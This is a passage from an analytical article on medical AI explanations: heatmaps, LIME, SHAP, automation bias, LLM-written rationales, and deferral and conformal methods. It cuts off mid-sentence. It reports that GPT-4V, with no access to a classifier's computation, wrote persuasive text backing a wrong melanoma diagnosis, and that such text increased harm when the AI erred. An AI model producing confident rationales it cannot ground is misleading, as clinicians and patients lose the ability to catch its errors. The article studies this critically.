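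The image features are still unreadable because each number may contribute to many patterns. Ghosh and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the 2,048 numbers for each small patch of the image into 16,384 new features, most of which are zero for any given patch. They estimated how much each new feature raised the predicted risk. To interpret an influential feature, they set it to zero and checked which sentence in the woman's report lost the most similarity to the image. If that sentence described a mass, they interpreted the feature as a sign of a mass.

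They say the sparse, rewritten features classify and locate findings with nearly the same accuracy as the originals. Predicting cancer years ahead may depend on patterns fainter than these visible findings, so the sparse features could still be less accurate for risk prediction.

The method of naming features also has weaknesses. It always picks the sentence that loses the most similarity, even if no sentence describes the feature. Reports from one of the hospitals average only 32 words, so there are few sentences to choose from. Radiologists also can't write about a sign of future risk that they don't recognise. The new version of Mirai still combines its features in a network that nobody can follow, so its sentences and heatmaps are post-hoc explanations whose faithfulness needs testing. The new AsymMirai has a readable last step, but it learned partly from Mirai's predictions and may reproduce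 some of Mirai's mistakes.

### How large a test would show equal accuracy?

Moffett and colleagues note that each model's confidence intervals for malignancy overlap between hospitals. A reader might conclude that IAIA-BL and VGG-16 are also about equally accurate, since their AUCs at Emory differ by only 0.06. The test was too small to support this. With 27 malignant and 76 benign images, a standard approximation gives the two AUCs standard errors of about s₁ = 0.060 and s₂ = 0.055. The standard error of the difference is

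√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r × s₁ × s₂),

where r is the correlation between the errors in the two AUCs. If r is 0.5, a plausible value for two models tested on the same images, the result is about 0.058. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from 0.05 in IAIA-BL's favour to 0.17 in VGG-16's favour. The result is compatible with equal accuracy and also with a large loss.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the 103 images came from only 58 women, so they are not independent. At the average of 1.8 images per woman, the 27 malignant images represent about 15 cancers.

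Showing that two such models differ by less than 0.02 in AUC would require an interval about a sixth as wide, and so about 32 times as many cases. The test set would need roughly 860 cancers and 2,400 benign masses, each from a different woman. At the screening example's rate of eight cancers per 1,000 women, finding 860 cancers would mean screening more than 100,000 women, about as many as took part in MASAI. A collection enriched with cancers would be quicker to assemble, but it would still need enough benign masses, which the iCAD set lacked.

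The comparison between Mirai and AsymMirai was large enough to detect a difference of 0.05, and it found one. The Emory test of IAIA-BL would probably have missed a difference of that size. A small study that finds no significant loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an interpretable image model is as accurate as a black-box one.

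## Do explanations of a black-box model expose its errors?

A hospital that wants the accuracy of a black box such as Mirai can keep the model and add post-hoc explanations. A radiologist who sees why the model gave a woman a low risk score might then notice bad reasons and overrule it. This works only if the explanation reflects what the model computed and leads the radiologist to reject wrong outputs without rejecting too many right ones.

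### How the common methods work

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most widely used ways to make a heatmap. An image network converts a picture into a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM works out how much the score for "cancer" would rise if the values in a grid rose slightly, and uses the average as that grid's weight. If A₁ to Aₖ are the grids and α₁ to αₖ their weights, then at each position

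heat = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₖAₖ).

The software then stretches the result over the image. Many networks shrink the image 32-fold in each direction before this step, so each grid cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a speck of calcium a few pixels wide fills a small part of one cell. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review of skin imaging, notes that Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions instead of precise structures. Other kinds of heatmap can change substantially after a small change to the image.

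LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the black box in the neighbourhood of one case. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, gets the black box's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to those predictions, usually a linear one. Copies that resemble the patient count for more. Apart from a penalty for complexity, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

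Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where z is an altered copy, w(z) is its closeness to the patient and f is the black box.

LIME's result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose a black box gives everyone under 60 a risk of 5% and everyone else a risk of 15%. For a patient aged 55, LIME finds no effect of age if the altered copies of the patient are aged 53 to 57, and a clear effect if they are aged 45 to 65. Both results describe the black box correctly over their own age range, but the doctor sees only one.

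SHAP divides a patient's predicted risk among the features by using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group has earned together. Suppose a model gives a risk of 1% to a patient with neither of two features, 5% with A alone, 3% with B alone and 13% with both. The patient with both has 12 points to explain. How much each feature adds depends on which one comes first:

| | A adds | B adds |
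|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 4 points | 8 points |
| B first, then A | 10 points | 2 points |
| Average | 7 points | 5 points |

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, so A gets 7 points and B gets 5. The pneumonia data has 46 features and therefore 2⁴⁶ combinations, or about 70 trillion, so the software usually samples them or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

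The shares always add up to the right total, but they don't show how much of the predicted risk comes from having both features. Alone, A adds 4 points and B adds 2. Another 6 points appear only when a patient has both, and the rule gives half of them to each feature. A doctor who reads "A: 7 points" might expect the prediction to fall by 7 points if the patient didn't have A. It would actually fall by 10, from 13% to 3%.

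### How faithful are explanations of tabular models?

One of Rudin's objections to post-hoc explanations is that if an explanation agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the black box on the other 10%. A doctor who can't tell which cases those are has a reason to doubt every explanation.

An explanation can also agree with a classifier on most cases and still be useless. In the screening example, the classifier cleared 9,787 of 10,000 women. A rule that clears everyone agrees with the classifier on 97.9% of cases, but disagrees on all 213 women it flagged, whose results a radiologist would most want explained.

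The objection still applies to SHAP, even though its shares add up exactly to the model's own prediction. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) show in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that this match is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a completely fabricated set of shares with the same total would also pass the check.

They propose a stricter test that uses the explanation to rebuild the model's predictions for new cases. For each feature, they averaged the SHAP values of many training cases within narrow ranges of the feature and joined the averages into a curve. For a new case, they read one value off each curve and added the values up. They did the same with LIME and with partial dependence, which gives the average prediction if every case had a certain value of a feature. They tested the rebuilt predictors on 13 real datasets with four kinds of black box, including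 random forests and neural networks.

The table gives the AUC for the true outcome, where that was a yes-or-no question, and the R² for reproducing the black box's own predictions:

| | AUC for the outcome | R² against the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 | 1 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 | |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.80 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 0.70 |
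| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.883 | |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.54 |

This partly answers Rudin, because a merely plausible explanation could not have ranked patients almost as well as the black box. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, R² fell from 0.80 to −0.42, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. The intact curves therefore contain information about the model.

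But the AUCs make the reply look stronger than it is. A linear model unrelated to the black box reaches 0.883, so much of the 0.895 reflects how easy these outcomes are to predict. The R² is a better measure of faithfulness, and the best explanations left a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions unexplained. The test also averages over many patients, so it shows that SHAP describes a model's general tendencies well but is weaker evidence that the breakdown for one unusual patient is right.

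The comparison with the additive model raises the most difficulty for post-hoc explanation. Selbæk and Hammer prove that, when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a black box. This summary leaves out the effects of combinations of features, which a hospital would also lose by fitting an additive model in the first place. The black box can still use combinations to predict, which probably accounts for most of its lead of 0.017. But an additive explanation is poorly suited to exposing errors that come from those combinations.

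Some standard scores for the quality of explanations don't detect damage at all. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately degraded explanations and checked six scores, including their own. Measures of simplicity, which are higher when an explanation concentrates on a few features, were higher for the damaged explanations than for the intact ones. A hospital therefore can't judge a supplier's explanations by a high score without knowing which score it is.

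### Tests of heatmaps on mammograms

To test a heatmap, researchers often check whether its hottest point falls inside a box that a radiologist has drawn around the lesion. The share of successes is called the Pointing Game score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which Grad-CAM scored 0.41 and two related methods scored 0.30 and 0.35, although the classifier performed acceptably. The scores hardly changed when the researchers counted only cancers that the classifier had correctly flagged, so its misses don't explain the poor result.

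In about six out of ten cases, Grad-CAM's hottest point was outside the lesion. Either the heatmap was unfaithful to the classifier, or it was faithful and the classifier relied on something elsewhere in the breast. The Pointing Game can't distinguish these possibilities, and it would give a perfect score even to a method that ignored the classifier and always highlighted the most suspicious mass. To test faithfulness, a researcher has to change the highlighted area and see whether the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the printed markers on chest X-rays.

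Pesapane and colleagues also point out that the lesion isn't always the right target for a heatmap. In one study of a model that predicts future cancer, the heatmaps concentrated on a lesion-like area when cancer was less than a year away, but reflected general properties of the breast, such as density, when it was more than three years away. A heatmap spread over the whole breast may accurately explain a long-range prediction, but it gives a radiologist no particular place to check.

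Their review covers 14 mammography studies published up to January 2026. Six used models designed to be interpretable, five used heatmaps or similar methods, and three measured the contributions of features. Five of the 14 offered only examples that looked plausible. Seven measured the quality of the explanations on their own data, and two did so on outside data. None tested whether explanations changed radiologists' decisions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review of 20 studies of scans at the bedside or in the clinic, also found none that measured an effect on decisions.

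### Can an explanation reveal an unknown shortcut?

Heatmaps have helped researchers find shortcuts. DeGrave's team noticed that heatmaps highlighted the letters at the edge of the X-rays, and a printed letter is obviously not a symptom. A chest drain is harder to recognise as a shortcut because it lies close to the collapsed lung. A heatmap that highlighted that area would look reassuring whether the network was using the lung or the drain.

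Some shortcuts are not located in any one part of an image. In the retinal collection where image width predicted the disease, the clue was the resolution of the whole picture. A heatmap always highlights some region, so it would still have marked part of the retina.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this problem in 2022, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on images to which they had added artificial shortcuts, so they knew what each network relied on. They then tested whether several kinds of explanation would reveal the shortcut to someone who didn't know which one to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a network used a shortcut when it didn't. A heatmap that shows no shortcut is therefore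 poor evidence that the model has none, and one that appears to show a shortcut needs to be checked with a second test.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, defend explanations but accept much of this for images. They write that when a heatmap highlights a kidney, nobody can know whether the network recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place. They argue that patient records are different because each input has a clear meaning. If SHAP attributes a high predicted risk to a patient's weight and blood glucose, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense.

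The pneumonia data support their distinction. If a network had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, SHAP would probably have given asthma a negative value for patients who had it, and a doctor could have recognised the mistake. But she would have had to look at the explanation for such a patient, and the value might have been small if the network had divided the effect between asthma and wheezing.

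Cinà and colleagues also argue that explanations are useful before a model reaches any patient. They write that developers discard most models because explanations show them to be clinically implausible, but give no figures. Developers do at least have time to examine hundreds of explanations and retrain the model, while a doctor in a clinic usually has only a few minutes to consider one patient.

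### What overriding has to achieve

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a doctor has the final say. When she overrides wrong advice, she corrects an error, and when she overrides right advice, she makes one. Her overrides improve on the model only if

0.10 × (share of wrong advice she overrides) > 0.90 × (share of right advice she overrides).

If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who reviews its advice can improve on its accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. If the model is right 98% of the time, she has to be more than 49 times as likely.

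Two different effects of an explanation can both improve her results. The figures below are invented, for 100 cases:

| | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Errors fixed | Errors added | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 5% | 4 | 4.5 | 89.5% |
| Explanation makes her more critical of bad advice | 60% | 5% | 6 | 4.5 | 91.5% |
| Explanation makes her more trusting | 20% | 1% | 2 | 0.9 | 91.1% |

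In the bottom row, the doctor is more accurate than she is without an explanation, but she catches only half as many of the model's errors. Average accuracy alone doesn't distinguish this case from the one in the row above. To find out whether explanations expose errors, researchers have to report results separately for cases where the advice is wrong.

The inequality gives all errors equal weight. In cancer screening, someone who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a needless recall would accept many wrong overrides of "no cancer" to catch one missed tumour.

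### Over-reliance on wrong advice

People often follow a computer's advice when they would have done better without it, which researchers call automation bias or over-reliance. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, where 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. According to HealthDay News (2023), the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

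The least experienced radiologists correctly rated 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for the most experienced. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still much less often than when the suggestion was right. Over-reliance doesn't explain the whole drop, because radiologists working alone also disagree about BI-RADS ratings. If the least experienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time by themselves, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

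AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a later experiment that focused on missed cancers. The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for a shorter time.

Heatmaps are less likely to expose a missed cancer than a false alarm. When a model raises a false alarm, the heatmap gives the radiologist a place to inspect, and she may find nothing there. When a model misses a cancer, it has usually detected little evidence in that part of the image, so the heatmap doesn't highlight it. The radiologist would have to notice the absence of colour in an area she has less reason to inspect.

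Dratsch suggested several remedies to RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the study: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities requires them to be calibrated, but it doesn't require explaining the model.

### Do explanations reduce over-reliance?

The clearest test is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), in which 457 American hospital clinicians read written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see a model's predictions alone or with heatmaps. They had deliberately biased some of the models, for example to give a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

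Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased advice, and the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The interval also includes the possibility that heatmaps recover more than half of the loss.

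Studies of skin cancer have given somewhat better results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) presents a system that marks regions of a skin lesion and describes them in dermatologists' terms. Dermatologists diagnosed lesions first alone, then with the AI's prediction, then with the explanations as well. The explanations increased their confidence and their trust in the system, though more trust helps only when the system is right. Accuracy did not improve significantly compared with the prediction alone.

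A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find a gain. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and explanations raised their accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with the same kind of AI without explanations, or about one extra correct diagnosis for every 36 images. This average doesn't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors or followed more of its correct advice.

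*A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested a prototype-based model for breast ultrasound instead of a post-hoc explanation. The model compares three kinds of ultrasound image with typical benign and malignant examples, and gives six scores showing how much each comparison contributed to the predicted risk. Its AUC was 0.902. Nine radiologists read 120 lesions, half of them malignant, first without the system and then with it. Junior radiologists, with at most two years of experience, tended to do better with the system, while senior radiologists, with an average of 14 years, became more confident.

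The juniors may have improved more because of the prediction than because of the reasons given for it. A junior who simply adopted an accurate model's answers would improve too. To isolate the effect of the six scores, researchers have to compare readers who see them with readers who see only the predicted risk.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* gives an example in which 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap accounted for only 0.8 points of the 6-point improvement, so comparing the explained AI only with no help would overstate its effect.

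### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write its reasons in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a heatmap. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared such text with other explanations in two experiments. In both, an image classifier made the diagnosis, and participants saw its prediction and confidence either alone or with a Grad-CAM heatmap, a set of similar images, or text written by the language model GPT-4V.

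GPT-4V wrote the reasons for a prediction made by a separate classifier. It had no access to the classifier's calculation, so it could only argue for the prediction by describing features of the image that fit the diagnosis. In one case, the classifier had mistaken an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the mistake by pointing out that the two halves of the mole didn't match.

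The first experiment had 623 members of the public, who each judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right about ten of the 12 and wrong about two. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
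| With text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm from wrong advice. The bottom row of the invented example shows this pattern, in which an explanation improves the average by making people more trusting. Wrong advice did more harm with text than with the prediction alone, and this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.035), although the overall differences between the four displays were not.

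Compared with the prediction alone, text explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. Text therefore raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than 58% of the time. In that case, a developer who looks only at the average would choose text, even though it leaves people least able to recognise the AI's mistakes.

The public also relied on poor explanations. Three dermatologists rated the quality of each explanation. When the AI was right, people followed low-quality text more than low-quality heatmaps or similar images. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

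The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They saw a photograph of a skin condition and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Their accuracy improved by 17.7 percentage points with text and by 25.8 with the prediction alone. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reported these two figures after *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The difference of 8.1 points was not significant (p = 0.27), and the 95% confidence interval ranged from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better. The trial therefore doesn't establish that text made physicians less accurate than the prediction alone did, but it doesn't support the idea that text helped them either.

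Wrong advice hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical training protected them, but the difficulty of the task could also explain the result. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The public started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could fall much further. Medical students deferred to the AI more often than physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise matters.

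The physicians also made limited use of the AI's correct advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only about a third of the time with its help. Their list of three diagnoses included the correct one in about 60% of cases, so they probably often ranked the AI's suggestion second or third. In a clinic, ranking it lower might be sensible caution, or it might delay the correct treatment.

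Text did have one measurable benefit for physicians. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows when she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague, even if her first guess is no more accurate.

Radiologists in another trial gained more from written reasons. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 American radiologists, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others used GPT-4 and saw either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

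The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) than the group that saw the plain diagnosis. The list of five gave no significant benefit over working alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

But the groups didn't receive the same diagnoses, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. Its step-by-step diagnosis was right in 80% of the 20 cases, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. The first two figures differ by one case. If the better diagnosis led every radiologist to get that case right instead of wrong, the group's accuracy would rise by 5 points, which is most of the 7.2-point advantage over the plain diagnosis. The real effect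 was probably smaller, but the trial can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of more accurate diagnoses. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage was no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.08).

### Why the results differ

Some experiments find that explanations help because they leave out the cases where explanations could do harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. When advice is always correct, anything that makes it more persuasive will raise accuracy. The paper lists this as a limitation. Its result fits the public's gain of 13.4 points from text when the AI was right, but the study could not show whether explanations also cause a loss like the public's 21.1 points when the AI was wrong.

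Explanations are probably also more likely to expose errors when people can check them for themselves. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* is one of the few studies in which explanations helped people to reject wrong advice. Its participants, who had no medical training, were trying to understand written radiology reports. When both they and the AI started with the wrong answer, seeing the explanation moved participants towards the right one. The researchers suggest that explanations made people reflect on their own decisions. Participants could also reread the report, whereas a member of the public who reads that a mole has an "irregular border" may not know how irregular a harmless mole's border can be.

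How much people defer to an AI depends on whether they see its advice before or after making their own diagnosis. In half of each experiment, Xu and colleagues asked participants for their own diagnosis first, and in the other half they showed the AI's advice first. They counted a participant as deferential if the participant was right only in cases where the AI was right. With the text explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. Average final accuracy was about the same in either order, but both groups did worse on the AI's mistakes when they had seen its advice first. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

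They also found that deferential members of the public had been less accurate to begin with, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the others, and they warn that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. Part of this difference follows from how deference was defined. Each person saw only two images that the AI got wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and had a 50% chance of being right on each would get both wrong a quarter of the time, and would then count as deferential. A less accurate person would be misclassified this way more often.

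Reviews that count favourable studies combine all these designs. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 reported a positive effect, six a mixed effect, four no effect and one a negative effect. Only six studies measured the effect on safety, and their results were less favourable: two were positive, one was mixed, one found no effect and two were negative.

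## Can a model refer its doubtful cases to a person?

A doctor who reads a heatmap or a written explanation still has to work out which of the model's outputs are wrong. Deferral software makes a first attempt at this by accepting the model's decision when its confidence is high and sending the other cases to a person. Deferral doesn't require anyone to understand how the model reached its predictions, so a hospital can use it with any black-box model.

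Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of 1,000 cases, and the 100 cases where its confidence is lowest contain 60% of those errors. If it refers those 100 cases to a person, it makes 20 errors on the other 900, and its error rate falls to about 2.2%. Referring 100 cases at random would leave the rate at 5% on average.

Referral reduces errors only if the person makes fewer than the 30 errors the model would have made on the referred cases. If she makes 10, the total falls from 50 to 30. Nobody reviews the cases the model kept, because its confidence in them was high, so the 20 errors among them still reach patients.

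### How a model measures doubt

The simplest measure uses the predicted probability p. For a yes-or-no question, a common formula is

doubt = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|,

which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. This suits a decision with a threshold of 50%. In the screening example, where a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold is about 2%. A woman with a 2% risk is the hardest to decide about, but the formula gives her a doubt of only 0.04. A clinic should therefore measure doubt by how close p is to its own threshold, and p has to be well calibrated. An overconfident model can give a cancer a probability of 0.1% and never refer it.

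A developer can also measure doubt by disagreement, training perhaps ten networks from different random starting points and referring the cases on which their outputs vary most. This catches errors that depend on the starting point but not errors that all ten networks share. If they all learned to recognise a collapsed lung by its chest drain, they will all classify a patient with an untreated collapsed lung as healthy.

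Software can also look for unfamiliar inputs, for example by measuring how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. This might flag a photograph from a new camera, but it may miss a rare tumour in an otherwise ordinary mammogram, especially if the network discarded the detail that makes the tumour unusual.

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared seven methods for choosing which cases to refer, using 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. Five methods measured the model's doubt, and two learned during training when to refer. With a good method, the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps should rise as it refers more cases. Accuracy rose with three of the doubt measures, including the simple formula above. It fell with another, which switches off random parts of the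 network and measures how the output changes.

The two learned methods helped at first, but one method's performance declined once it referred more than about 15% of cases, and the other's declined after about 40%. One of them had learned to refer mainly patients with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

Most of the doubt scores were close to zero, so the models were overconfident, and a small change in the threshold sometimes made a model refer every case. When the researchers added noise to the photographs, only two of the seven methods still worked as intended. All the models classified photographs from a camera absent from the training data so badly that testing referral on them would have been pointless.

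### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers with a mathematical guarantee. To get 95% coverage, a developer takes n cases with known answers that played no part in training. For each one, she computes

s = 1 − (probability the model gave to the correct answer).

She sorts these scores and takes the kth smallest, q, where k is 0.95 × (n + 1) rounded up. With 999 cases, q is the 950th smallest score. For a new patient, the set contains every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q. If the set contains only "cancer" or only "no cancer", the model decides. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a person.

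The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 95%,

provided that the n cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Random samples from one population meet this condition. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the k smallest. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, but an inaccurate model will refer more patients. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the guarantee may no longer hold.

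Conformal coverage of 95% is an average over all patients, so it does not guarantee 95% coverage for any particular group. If coverage is 96% for a common group and 76% for a group that makes up 5% of cases, the average is

0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 76% = 95%.

Averages can be even more misleading when a condition is rare. Giving every screened woman the set "no cancer" would also achieve 95% coverage, but the set would be wrong for every woman with cancer.

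The guarantee also covers the referred cases. Their sets contain both answers and so can't be wrong, which makes the overall error rate lower than the rate on the cases the model decides. If a model refers 20% of patients and its sets are wrong for 5% of all patients, it is wrong for 5/80, or 6.25%, of the patients it decides.

A developer can calibrate each group separately, which gives each one its own guarantee. For 95% coverage, each group needs at least 19 calibration cases. With fewer, k is larger than n and everyone in the group has to get both answers. The developer also needs to know which group a new patient belongs to. She can know a patient's age group, but not whether the patient has a rare type of cancer that nobody has diagnosed yet.

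### Comparing the model with the person

A model's uncertainty is not enough reason to refer a case to a person, who may find it even harder. Learning-to-defer systems therefore estimate whether the model or the person is more likely to be right. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, CoDoC, from Google and DeepMind.

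To decide whether to refer a case, CoDoC uses only the score from an existing AI. Its developers give it past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It estimates how well the AI and the clinicians do at each score, and defers to the clinicians in the range where they do better. Earlier work had set cut-offs on the score directly. When the past data contain few cancers, many different cut-offs fit equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* describes a German study that tested referral on nearly 1.2 million mammograms.

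The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the first CoDoC setting, readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms than with two readers, although the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 21%, or 200 women. The second setting found about 14 more cancers than the two readers but caused about 250 more false alarms. The researchers classed its specificity as "non-inferior" because they allowed a margin of five percentage points, which would permit almost 1,300 extra false alarms.

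CoDoC also helped when the researchers moved the AI to an American population it had not seen in training and tuned the deferral rule on local cases. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5% to 15%, but for only three of five commercial tuberculosis systems. For the two most accurate systems, even a more flexible rule that learned from the test data itself hardly improved on the AI alone. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a deferral system.

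A rule based on one score has to treat everyone with the same score alike. If a woman with an unusual cancer gets the same low score as thousands of healthy women, CoDoC can refer her only by referring all of them. In MASAI, a radiologist still saw every low-scoring case.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a more recent Dutch study in which the AI had a separate measure of uncertainty, based on its scores for the most suspicious region. Researchers used half of 41,469 past examinations to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The AI alone decided the 38% of examinations where its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the rest. The results hardly changed, with recalls going from 23.9 to 23.6 per 1,000 and cancers found from 6.7 to 6.6 per 1,000.

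The AI's AUC was 0.96 for its certain predictions and 0.87 for its uncertain ones, so its measure of uncertainty was informative. But it would have cleared, with high certainty, a 52-year-old woman whose early cancer the screening programme found. The first radiologist also saw nothing wrong, and the woman was diagnosed because the second radiologist disagreed. The AI alone would also have made the decision for 19% of the women recalled. Sarah Verboom, one of the researchers, suggested that radiologists could check those recalls as well.

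*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays for 14 conditions. The AI was 92.0% accurate, radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%. A standard deferral system, which either lets the AI decide or refers the case to a radiologist, reached only 92.0%. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system could also refer a case together with the AI's output, and it referred 38% of cases.

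That is a large gain, but the routing model did just as well when its only input was the name of the condition. It had learned which reader was better at which condition, and that alone can't identify an unusual patient. The researchers also combined up to ten radiologists' readings into one, so a single radiologist might do worse. They found gains on two larger datasets too, but the AI predictions and AI-assisted readings in those tests were simulated.

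### Readable rules with a fallback

A hybrid model uses readable rules when they are good enough and refers the remaining cases to a black box or a person. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, a preprint from October 2026, tests a hybrid model on the allocation of donated kidneys. American organ procurement organizations normally offer a kidney to patients in order of priority. If they expect many refusals, they can offer it out of order to place it before it deteriorates, which is unfair to the patients they skip.

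The model estimates the probability p that one of the first 100 offers will succeed. The penalty is set at 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence and 0.5 for needlessly skipping patients. The expected penalty is therefore 1 − p for keeping the kidney in sequence and 0.5p for skipping patients, and the two are equal when p is 2/3. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for p and decides a case only if the whole interval is on one side of 2/3. If the interval is 0.918 to 0.939, the kidney stays in sequence, but if it is 0.486 to 0.710, the rule does not decide the case.

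A decision tree and a set of 80 rules from a random forest both worked this way. Together they decided 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys, at an average decision cost 9.1% higher than that of XGBoost, the black box:

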